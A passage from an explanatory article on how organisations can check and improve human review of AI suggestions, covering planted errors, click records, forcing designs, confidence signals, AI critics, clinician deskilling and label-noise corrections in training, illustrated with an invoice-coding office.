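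Screeners who had caught more of the fakes were also more likely to catch real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry the items through security. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fakes. Planted errors may therefore be better for showing which reviewers are more careful than for showing how many natural errors they catch. A firm still needs a blind audit to measure how many they catch.

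Crowdsourcing companies do much the same with *known-answer questions*, also called gold questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked 90 online annotators which of two AI responses was better. Some questions were checks, either ordinary-looking comparisons with a clear answer or obvious attention tests ("Please select the first option"), which someone who is barely reading can still notice. Failing an ordinary-looking check was a better sign that an annotator's other answers were poor than failing an obvious test.

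### Do planted errors make people more careful?

Planted errors and click records can show who is really checking, but perhaps only for the kind of error the organisation plants. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls, when only one display in ten had a T. Adding 50 displays that all had a T, and showing students where it was after they answered, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed rare.

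In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When the extra displays contained only one of the two letters, students found more of that letter in the ordinary displays but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often in the extra displays. By analogy, an office that plants the code "travel" on invoices for printer paper may train its clerks to notice misplaced travel codes while still confirming "marketing" for design tools.

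A final experiment compared extra displays with and without feedback. Even without feedback, students got better at finding the letter that appeared in most of the extra displays, apparently because it seemed more common. They got better at finding the less frequent letter only with feedback.

Feedback also helped in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers drew boxes around every face in a photograph, and their boxes overlapped the correct ones by 73.7% on average. Paying per face, offering bonuses for extra work, splitting up the task and having workers build on each other's boxes all failed to improve the overlap. It rose to 75.5% when workers were given known-answer photographs and then shown the correct boxes beside their own. A version with warnings and bonuses raised it to about 7%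 above the original level. The workers were learning how to draw good boxes as well as finding out that somebody was checking, so the gain is weak evidence of what hidden tests would do.

Evidence from real work is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at airports that hadn't. Screeners at the airports that used it also found the work more engaging. Other differences between the airports could explain some of the gap in detection.

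### Planting errors well

The model's own past mistakes are a good source of realistic errors. A firm can take wrong codes found in a blind audit and show them to clerks who haven't seen those invoices, but it needs the right mix of errors that clerks originally caught and missed. In the earlier audit, 53 of the 75 wrong codes came from rejected suggestions, although clerks had missed about as many errors overall as they caught. Replaying all 75 would include too many easy errors and make d look too high.

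Liu and colleagues point out that the right answer also has to be certain, because otherwise a reviewer who seems to have missed an error may have thoughtfully disagreed. They suggest choosing the questions on which an AI model is most confident and having experts check them. But the cases with the most certain answers tend to be easy, which makes them less useful for measuring d. Hard cases that an expert has settled are better, though they take more work to prepare.

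How often a firm should plant errors depends partly on how often the model is wrong. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 invoices doubles the number of errors a clerk sees, and people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. This is useful if the firm plants errors all year, but if it plants them for only one week, it will measure clerks when they are more alert than usual and overestimate d for the other 51 weeks.

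Hettiachchi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb, from research on estimating quantities such as prices, that the number of known-answer questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. This gives 20 questions for 400 labels and 100 for 10,000. The airport results suggest that 20 is far too few for deciding whether somebody needs retraining. A small set also becomes less useful over time, because workers start to recognise repeated questions.

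Tying pay to the results creates another problem. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who earns a bonus for scoring above a threshold. With more known-answer questions, her score becomes more predictable, so she can cut her effort until she only just passes, and luck still affects whether she gets the bonus. Even under the best bonus scheme, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if she never adjusted her effort. Going from 25 to 100 questions reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

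Reviewers can be told that some errors are planted without being told which ones. Airport screeners know that some threats are fake, and their scores on these still predict their performance in covert tests. Duolingo's secrecy gave a truer picture of ordinary behaviour, but secrecy is hard to maintain once the results come out, and staff may resent it. Frequent feedback motivates screeners and could therefore improve detection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, but it also shows reviewers what planted cases look like. One compromise is to collect results quietly for a month and then go through the missed errors with the clerks.

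Planted errors must also stay out of real decisions. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who caught a fake had to inspect the same bag again without it. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who have only seen fake threats may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake. Duolingo avoided the problem by using finished cases. That seems the only responsible choice in medicine, where a missed error could reach a patient.

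An accounting firm could attach a hidden marker to each wrong code it plants. Its software would then restore the right code before posting the invoice, whatever the clerk did, and exclude the case from the training data and the acceptance rate. Without the marker, 20 planted errors in 1,000 invoices would add about 10 wrong labels to the 50 that the original clerk already confirms.

### Does a fast click mean a careless one?

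Click records take less effort than planted errors because software can collect them automatically. Evidence is mixed on the most obvious measure, how long a reviewer took. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long participants spent on the task and how accurate they were. Participants averaged 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. They also spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

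Once the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, attitudes to AI and experimental conditions, slower participants did turn out to be more accurate and miss fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Perhaps people who look for longer start to see problems that aren't there, or perhaps unsure people take longer and reject figures to be safe.

Differences in difficulty also make review time hard to interpret. A hard case takes longer and still produces more mistakes, while a clerk who has coded the same phone bill every month for three years needs only a second. Better work can even take less time. The crowdworkers who received feedback on their boxes drew better ones and spent 168 seconds per photograph, compared with 183 for those who received none.

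Extreme speed is better evidence that someone isn't checking. Nobody can read an invoice in half a second, and the student in the German study who averaged less than a second per tweet was plainly not reading. A record that the clerk never opened the invoice would be stronger evidence than any timing, although leaving the phone bill unopened may be sensible. For less extreme speeds, a firm can check whether its clerks miss more planted errors when they decide quickly. If they don't, the firm has no reason to tell them to slow down.

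### Runs of approvals and changes of mind

Long runs of approvals are common when most suggestions are right, so a long run does not by itself show that a reviewer has stopped checking. The original clerk confirms 90.5% of suggestions. If her verdicts come in random order, the chance that any given 30 in a row are all approvals is 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. She rejects 95 codes in every 1,000, and a new run can begin after each rejection, so she should produce about five runs of 30 or more in every 1,000 codes. If the model is right 98% of the time, even a perfect reviewer has a 13% chance of approving 100 suggestions in a row.

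A run of approvals is much more informative if it contains a known error. Beck and colleagues suggest watching for participants who accept or reject every suggestion. In their experiment, anyone who accepted all ten figures had missed at least four errors. An office doesn't normally know where the errors are, but it could plant one in the middle of a run to see whether the clerk is still reading.

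Later changes can expose approvals that reviewers gave too quickly. Ortmann Lee describes users who accept an AI's output and then rewrite or delete it. A system that stops recording once the user clicks accept counts this as a success, so she recommends also saving the difference between what the AI proposed and what the user kept. But a reviewer with few reversals isn't necessarily careful, since a clerk who never rechecks her approvals will have fewer reversals than one who regularly finds and corrects her mistakes.

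Rejections can also give the model misleading feedback. Duolingo's software used to tell proctors that it had detected headphones and ask only whether to flag the session. If the candidate was wearing a hearing aid, the proctor rightly answered no, but the model got feedback that nothing resembling headphones was there. Asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether the candidate broke a rule prevents this mislabeling.

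## Which changes to the review step improve the judgements?

If a firm's clerks miss half of the wrong codes, the firm can change what the clerks see before they decide, what it asks them, or which invoices they review. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on doctors and online volunteers. Some helped, but the most intuitive one did badly in a recent trial.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

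If a suggestion pulls a reviewer's judgement towards it, an obvious remedy is to hide it until she has given her own answer. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing the task so that people must think about a case before accepting the AI's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found early support for the idea. They analysed answers from 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Each participant used two of six designs. One of the six had no AI, and two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. The other three, called forcing designs, made participants answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

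The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Participant chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions with no AI. Overall, people were about as accurate with the forcing designs as when the suggestion appeared at once. They removed the right ingredient 57% and 56% of the time, respectively, compared with 42% without AI. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, people using the forcing designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72% when the suggestion appeared at once).

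That trade-off may still be worthwhile for training, because a model learns copied mistakes more readily than scattered ones. Copied AI mistakes made up about 12% of all answers with the forcing designs, compared with 16% when the suggestion appeared immediately.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they trusted and liked their version more. If an office lets its clerks pick their review software, they may therefore choose the one with which they miss the most errors.

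People don't always stick to a good first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts estimated whether a measurement was above or below 25%, both on their own and with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of 25% in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The difference between 29 and 38 could easily be chance, but the advice clearly didn't reliably improve on the experts' own estimates.

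### An AI that gradually breaks down

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested having people answer before seeing the recommendation of an AI that got worse over time. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but chose its recommendations themselves so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten.

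Half the physicians saw the recommendation before they listened. The others listened, gave an answer, and could change it after seeing the recommendation.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

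In the group that answered first, the physicians' initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so they hadn't become worse at hearing murmurs. The change was in how often they abandoned a right answer. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers, so any physician who disagreed with it was right.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians gave way because their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Confidence in their initial answers had clearly dropped by the third block, but trust in the AI had clearly dropped only by the fourth. Someone who has read that a system is 96% accurate, and keeps disagreeing with it, may conclude that she is the one making mistakes. Answering first could make this worse because it shows her every disagreement, whereas a physician who sees the recommendation first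 may never notice that she would have answered differently.

Answering first may not have done any harm. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points, slightly more than the gap itself. Averaged over all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well. The last block also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so it is unclear what the physicians were reacting to. But the trial does not support the idea that a reviewer who has committed to an answer will defend it.

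For an organisation that trains on the results, though, the first answer is valuable even if the reviewer later changes it, because the suggestion didn't influence it. From the second block onwards, the physicians' unaided answers were more accurate than their AI-assisted ones, so a system that stores only the final answer loses the more accurate label. Storing both also shows which cases need a third opinion.

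A clerk who has to code every invoice herself before seeing the AI's suggestion saves very little time. She could instead code only a random tenth of them before seeing the suggestion, which would give the firm a steady supply of independent labels and keep most of the time savings.

### A traffic light for suggestions

It takes less effort to leave the suggestion on the screen and tell reviewers how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. The 72 physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

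One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two *nudges*, cues that steer people's attention without restricting their choices. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests to remind people that it makes mistakes. The second was a coloured signal for each case.

According to the trial's registry entry at ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models, including GPT-5.1 itself, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the signal's colour. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models report complete confidence.

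Qazi and colleagues report that the group with nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In their earlier trial, faulty advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudges may have offset about half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

This is encouraging, since the nudges take physicians almost no time. But the score covers the whole diagnosis, including how well physicians weighed the evidence and chose the next steps, so it doesn't show how many of the errors they caught. The physicians also received both nudges together, so either one alone might have produced the whole effect. My main doubt is that researchers had inserted the errors into the recommendations, and three good language models may spot such errors much more easily than mistakes that a language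 model makes by itself.

### Do explanations and confidence figures help?

An explanation can help a reviewer catch an error if it gives her something she can check quickly, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments. But it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as supporting citations seemed to do for physicians.

Explanations did little to protect people from wrong suggestions in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. People who saw a wrong suggestion with an explanation did far worse than people without AI. The experiment didn't test suggestions without explanations, so the explanations may have made people's judgements worse, slightly better or no different.

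The form of the AI's explanation seems to affect reviewers' judgements. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Step-by-step reasoning from the AI improved their accuracy most. A differential diagnosis, which lists several conditions that might explain the findings, made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Perhaps this is because a radiologist can check each step against the scan, while a list of possibilities mainly makes the AI look thorough.

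Doctors also use the quality of the reasoning to judge the answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors reviewed an AI agent's reasoning and the tools it had used. They rejected the reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained made-up claims, and in 49 of those they also did not fully trust the final answer. When the reasoning satisfied them, they were very willing to act on the plan. But sound-looking reasoning was an imperfect guide, because doctors still trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones.

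When a clerk reviews an invoice, an explanation like "design tools usually count as marketing" persuades without helping. Highlighting the line that names the product and showing the firm's written rule for software subscriptions next to it would let the clerk see the mistake.

Confidence figures have a similar weakness. One version of the meal experiment showed the AI's confidence when it was low, which made no significant difference compared with showing the explanation alone. In the heart-sound trial, the advertised accuracy of 96% may have led physicians to doubt themselves long after it was no longer true. A figure helps only if it is lower for wrong suggestions than for right ones. If the model gives "marketing" a confidence of 97% on every design-tool invoice, displaying the number will make the clerk less likely to question the suggestion.

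### Asking two questions instead of one

An AI sometimes learns the wrong lesson because of how the review form is designed, even when the reviewer is right. Duolingo asked proctors a single yes-or-no question about headphones, so a proctor's correct ruling on a hearing aid counted against the software's detection.

Suppose the software reports headphones in 100 sessions. In 70 the candidate is wearing headphones, in 20 a hearing aid, and in 10 nothing of the kind. With one button, careful proctors answer no 30 times, so the software appears to be right 70% of the time, even though it correctly detected a headphone-like object in 90% of the sessions. Worse, 20 of the 30 rejections would train it to ignore objects it had recognised correctly.

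Ortmann Lee recommends asking about the violation and the detection separately, which needn't double the work. If a proctor upholds the violation, the detection must have been right, so the software has to ask about the detection only when the proctor rejects the violation. In the example, that adds 30 clicks for every 100 sessions.

An accounting firm could separate its questions in the same way. A clerk may reject the suggested category "software" because she knows the director bought the design tool for personal use. The model identified the product correctly but had no information about who would use it. If the clerk can record "right product, private purchase", the rejection won't teach the model that design tools aren't software.

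Splitting a decision can go too far. Ortmann Lee describes programmers who face a huge set of changes from a coding agent, approve it and inspect it later, and others who have to approve every file and end up clicking yes repeatedly. She suggests that the agent set out its assumptions and plan early, then present the work in steps large enough to be worth thinking about. She would also slow people down only where a mistake would be serious, as in a ruling on cheating. Duolingo applies the same principle by requiring proctors to find evidence in the video, rather than rely on the alert alone, before they uphold an alert.

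Ortmann Lee doesn't report separate tests of these design recommendations. The case for asking two questions is still strong, because it depends on what the database records and would hold even if proctors' judgement didn't improve.

### Sending only doubtful cases to an expert

Many organisations can't afford careful review of every suggestion, so they apply the ones the model is confident about and send the rest to an expert. Take 1,000 invoices with 100 wrong codes, divided like this (the numbers are invented):

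| | Model is confident | Model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong codes | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong codes the expert catches | 0 | 56 |

The expert reads only a fifth of the invoices but catches 80% of the errors in them. That leaves 44 wrong codes among all 1,000 invoices, compared with 50 when the original clerk checked every one. The expert also finds it easier to stay alert, because 35% of the codes she sees are wrong instead of 10%.

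Nobody checks the 30 confident errors, so they go uncorrected. If the firm adds the automatically applied codes to the training data, the model will learn from those errors. Retraining may reduce the 70 uncertain errors while leaving the 30 confident ones as they are.

Careless approvals also tend to produce confident errors. If clerks have wrongly approved "marketing" for most design tools over the past year, the model will have learned to suggest it with high confidence. If only low-confidence suggestions are sent for review, those invoices will never reach the only people who could have noticed the mistake.

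Routing by disagreement has a similar gap. For *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed reference labels for the teaching moves, such as prompting or giving an explanation, in 1,881 messages from online maths tutors. One researcher and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash separately labelled every message. They disagreed on 501, and an outside reviewer chose between the two labels without knowing which was Gemini's. The reviewer chose Gemini's label 53% of the time.

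The other 1,380 labels became reference answers without further checking. If the reviewer was right, the researcher had mislabelled at least 14% of all the messages and Gemini at least 12%. They probably also made some of the same mistakes, which the procedure could not detect.

The remedy is to also send the expert a random sample of the cases that look easy. Suppose the firm processes 1,000 invoices a month, and the expert checks 50 of the 800 codes the AI assigned with high confidence. She will check 600 of these codes in a year. About 22 will be wrong, which should be enough to show whether the errors come from a few suppliers.

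### AI that checks the AI

A second AI system can criticise suggestions before a person sees them, or do some of the checking itself, as the AI verifiers did for SAM 3. Ahtisham and colleagues tested this on the tutoring messages. GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, labelled each message. Then the same model or one of the other two checked the label against the written definitions and kept or changed it.

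Agreement with the reference answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, nearly doubled when models checked their own labels and rose by 37% on average when they checked each other's. Some pairs did better than self-checking, but others made the labels worse. The researchers attribute this variation to differences in how strict the checking models were.

A second check by an AI can remove many careless mistakes, even if the model is checking its own work. The size of the gain is less certain, because Gemini helped to produce the reference answers. If the check moved labels towards an interpretation that AI models share, it would count as an improvement even if that interpretation was wrong.

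When a critic helps a person, the result also depends on how the person reacts. Suppose the clerk alone catches 50 of 100 wrong codes. A critic then flags some of the wrong codes, and she catches 80% of those. The table shows how many she catches in total, depending on how carefully she reads the rest.

| | She still catches half of the unflagged errors | She catches only a tenth of the unflagged errors |
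|---|---|---|
| Critic flags 60 of the 100 errors | 68 | 52 |
| Critic flags 30 of the 100 errors | 59 | 31 |

If she keeps reading the unflagged invoices as before, even a weak critic helps. If she treats the lack of a flag as a sign that the code is right, a good critic is barely better than none, and a weak one makes her judgements much worse. These numbers are assumptions, but the physicians' traffic light poses the same risk, because a green signal on a wrong recommendation could lead them to relax on the case where they most need to think.

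A critic may miss a model's errors because models often learn from similar data and can make the same mistakes. If both put design tools under "marketing", the critic won't flag the error. A firm should test a critic on errors that a blind audit has found in its own model's output. It should also measure the clerk's detection rate with the critic switched on, because the critic's score alone can't show whether she has stopped reading.

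### Keeping the skill to check

All of these changes assume that the reviewer could find the right answer by herself, an ability she may lose if she rarely has to use it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was used. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total.

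Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, the figure was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Because this was an observational study, something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, though more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced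 adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

The journal later published several letters about the study. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole bowel wall. They argue that this shift is harmful only if doctors can no longer cope when the AI fails. They recommend practising regularly with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials. They add that if AI weakens doctors' unaided work, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may exaggerate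 its benefit.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
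|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The results are still consistent with a moderate loss, such as a fall of about 5 points among the experienced doctors. Some inexperienced doctors also performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period.

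The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed any decline in finding those.

The Polish results also raise a doubt about AI-free practice as a remedy. Of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the study after the AI was introduced, doctors did 648 (47%) without it. They were already getting far more unaided practice than any office is likely to schedule, and if AI did cause the fall, that practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

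Unaided practice is easier to justify in an office than in a clinic, where switching off a helpful system may delay a patient's diagnosis. If a clerk codes 50 of every 1,000 invoices without seeing a suggestion, the firm loses only the extra time the work takes. The firm can also compare her answers with the model's hidden suggestions and track each month whether she still knows the accounts.

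## Can training correct for careless approvals?

Some wrong approvals will reach the training data however well a firm designs its review step. Training can correct for some of them if the program treats each approval as stronger or weaker evidence that the suggestion is right, not as proof. Clicks alone can't show how strong that evidence is, so each method below needs other information.

### How much is a confirmation worth?

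The probability that a confirmed label is correct is the share of suggestions that are both correct and confirmed, divided by the acceptance rate:

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

Suppose 90% of the AI's suggested labels are correct (p = 0.9) and clerks wrongly reject 5% of the correct ones (f = 0.05). If a clerk catches 90% of the errors, 98.8% of the labels she confirms are correct. For a clerk who catches only 30%, the figure is 92.4%. Reviewers do differ in how many errors they catch. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, for example, people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors.

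A training program can use these probabilities as weights by multiplying the penalty for each example by the chance that its label is right. The second clerk's labels then count only about 6% less than the first clerk's, although they are wrong more than six times as often. This small reduction is reasonable if her errors are scattered across many accounts, because the correct labels will easily outnumber them.

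Differences in p can matter more. Suppose the model is right on 60% of invoices from new suppliers and 99.5% of phone bills. When the original clerk (d = 0.5) confirms a code, it is correct 74% of the time for a new supplier and 99.7% of the time for a phone bill. To calculate these figures, the firm needs planted errors to estimate d, known correct suggestions to estimate f, and a blind audit to estimate p for each kind of invoice. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for the audit because the model can be confidently wrong. If it wrongly labels every design tool "marketing" with 97% confidence, the formula gives each confirmed label about a 98% chance of being correct.

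Giving each reviewer a single weight fails for a similar reason. The clerk in the retraining example caught 80% of the easy errors but only 5% of the 40 hard ones. Suppose those 40 are all design-tool invoices that belong under "software", and she confirms "marketing" for 38 of them and corrects 2. At her average weight of 94.5%, "marketing" gets a total of about 36 and "software" gets about 2. The 38 confirmations would need a weight of about 5% or less for "software" to have the higher total.

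Some statistical models estimate both how reliable each reviewer is and how hard each case is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes one called GLAD, from 2009. But GLAD bases its estimates on the reviewers' labels, so it would rate a case as easy if every reviewer got it wrong in the same way.

### When more confirmations don't help

As with the Dawid-Skene method, treating clerks' verdicts as independent makes their agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is. If ten clerks like the one in the retraining example all confirm a code, a calculation that assumes independence gives a 99.98% chance that the code is correct. The true figure is 95.7%, because the clerks confirm hard errors as often as they confirm correct codes.

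Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that treating reviewers' verdicts as independent can make a system arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their method considers both the possibility that reviewers agree because the label is right and the possibility that a shared bias leads them to accept a wrong one. After each verdict, it updates the probabilities and decides whether to accept the label, request another check or a new label, send the case to an arbiter, or leave it unresolved.

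Another check is useless if reviewers would approve a suggestion equally often whether it was right or wrong. A new label can help if the reviewers' bias toward approval affects it differently. For example, a clerk who would accept "marketing" as the suggested account for an invoice might write "software" if she had to name the account herself.

Tracking label accuracy and bias together, rather than separately, cut the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% in simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable. The gain is modest, and the method requires knowing beforehand how strongly the bias affects each kind of check. A firm can learn this only by comparing its clerks' verdicts with independent answers.

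### Subtracting the pull of a suggestion

Another method is to measure how much suggestions inflate acceptance and then subtract the excess. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, developed a correction called CleverLabel for images that people classify differently. They found that the share of people who accept a proposed class, A, rises almost in a straight line with P, the share who would have chosen it unaided:

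A = δ + (1 − δ)P.

Here δ is the share of people who would accept a class that nobody would have chosen unaided. The researchers use 0.99 instead of 1. Rearranging gives P = (A − δ) / (1 − δ).

Suppose ten clerks see the suggestion "marketing" for the same invoice. Seven accept it, two choose "software" and one chooses "office supplies". If δ is 0.4, then P is (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 50%. The method divides the other 50% in proportion to the rejecting clerks' choices, which gives "software" 33% and "office supplies" 17%.

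Across four image collections, δ ranged from about 10%, for small photographs of animals and vehicles, to 58%, for plankton. Showing a proposal raised the proposed class's average share by about 5 to 12 percentage points, and CleverLabel removed 20% to 65% of that increase.

Penquitt and colleagues applied the correction to the image collections they relabelled. To measure the bias, they had 11 people classify each of 1,000 random objects per collection without a proposed class, and did the same for each group of classes in COCO, the largest collection. They shuffled the objects to keep annotators from repeating the same answer out of habit. Each answer took about twice as long without a proposed class as with one.

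They then used half of these objects to choose among 371 versions of the correction. Some versions used the CleverLabel formula, while simpler ones multiplied the proposed class's share by a fixed factor and rescaled all shares to total 100%. With a factor of 0.5, a share of 80% becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%, while a unanimous vote stays at 100%.

The table gives the average share of annotators who chose the proposed class.

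| Objects | No proposal | Proposal shown | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects (COCO) | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |
| Everyday photographs (Pascal VOC) | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| Street scenes (KITTI) | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

Simple down-weighting worked best for the first two rows, and the CleverLabel formula worked best for the other two. On KITTI, people chose the proposed class slightly less often when they saw the proposal, so there was no inflation to remove. The results include the objects used to choose the correction, so the correction may do slightly worse on new objects.

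The averages also make the correction look more effective than it is for individual labels. For kitchen objects, the correction removed 57% of the average inflation, but the votes on each object moved only 9% closer to the unaided votes. A training program learns from individual labels, so the 9% figure is more relevant.

An office also usually has one click per invoice, not 11 votes, and Schmarje and colleagues found that the formula helped mainly when each image had about 20 annotations or more. To use the formula, the office would have to pool similar invoices and measure how clerks code some of them unaided. Even then, the formula recovers what the clerks would have answered without a suggestion, which may still be wrong. If even a small bias is unacceptable, Schmarje and colleagues recommend leaving out proposals unless they make the work at least three times faster, whereas Penquitt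 and colleagues' proposals only doubled the speed.

### A matrix of likely mistakes

Training can also correct for particular confusions between classes. A *noise-transition matrix* gives, for each true class, the chance that each possible label ends up in the database. Take the earlier office where the model suggested "marketing" for every design tool and the clerks corrected 40% of the invoices. Suppose experts working unaided establish these rates:

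| True account | Stored as "software" | Stored as "marketing" |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 40% | 60% |
| Marketing | 5% | 95% |

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways to use such a matrix. In *forward correction*, the program converts the model's prediction of the true account into a prediction of the stored label before calculating the penalty. If the model gives "software" a probability of s, the chance that the stored label is "software" is

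0.4s + 0.05(1 − s).

For design tools, 40% of the stored labels are "software". Ordinary training would bring s to 0.4, so the model would keep suggesting "marketing". With forward correction, the prediction matches the stored labels when 0.4s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.4, which gives s = 1. The model learns to suggest "software" even though most of its training labels were "marketing".

The alternative, *backward correction*, uses the inverse of the matrix to adjust the penalties so that, on average, they equal the penalties from clean labels. Forward correction worked better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. Neither method works if both rows of the matrix are the same, because the stored label then carries no information about the true account.

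Researchers can estimate the matrix from a small set of trusted labels. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) first trained a model on the unreliable labels and ran it on the trusted examples. They averaged its predictions for each true class to get the matrix, then used the matrix to train a second model. In one test, 5% of the photographs had trusted labels, and the researchers switched a share of the other labels in each class to a particular wrong class, varying the share from none to all. The average error rate was 53.3% without correction and 6.6% with it.

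This is encouraging, because careless approvals produce systematic errors like these. But the researchers generated the errors from a matrix, so the chance of a mistake depended only on the true class. In an office, it also depends on the invoice. Suppose design tools make up a tenth of the invoices that belong under "software" and clerks code the rest correctly. The matrix would then show 6% of all software invoices stored as "marketing", not the 60% that applies to design tools. For design tools, the equation becomes 0.94s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.4, so s is about 0.39 and the model still suggests "marketing".

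Design tools need their own matrix, so somebody must first notice the problem. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes noise that varies from case to case as a more challenging setting. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) warns that large errors in the estimated matrix can significantly reduce a model's accuracy.

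### Correcting a total with a small audit

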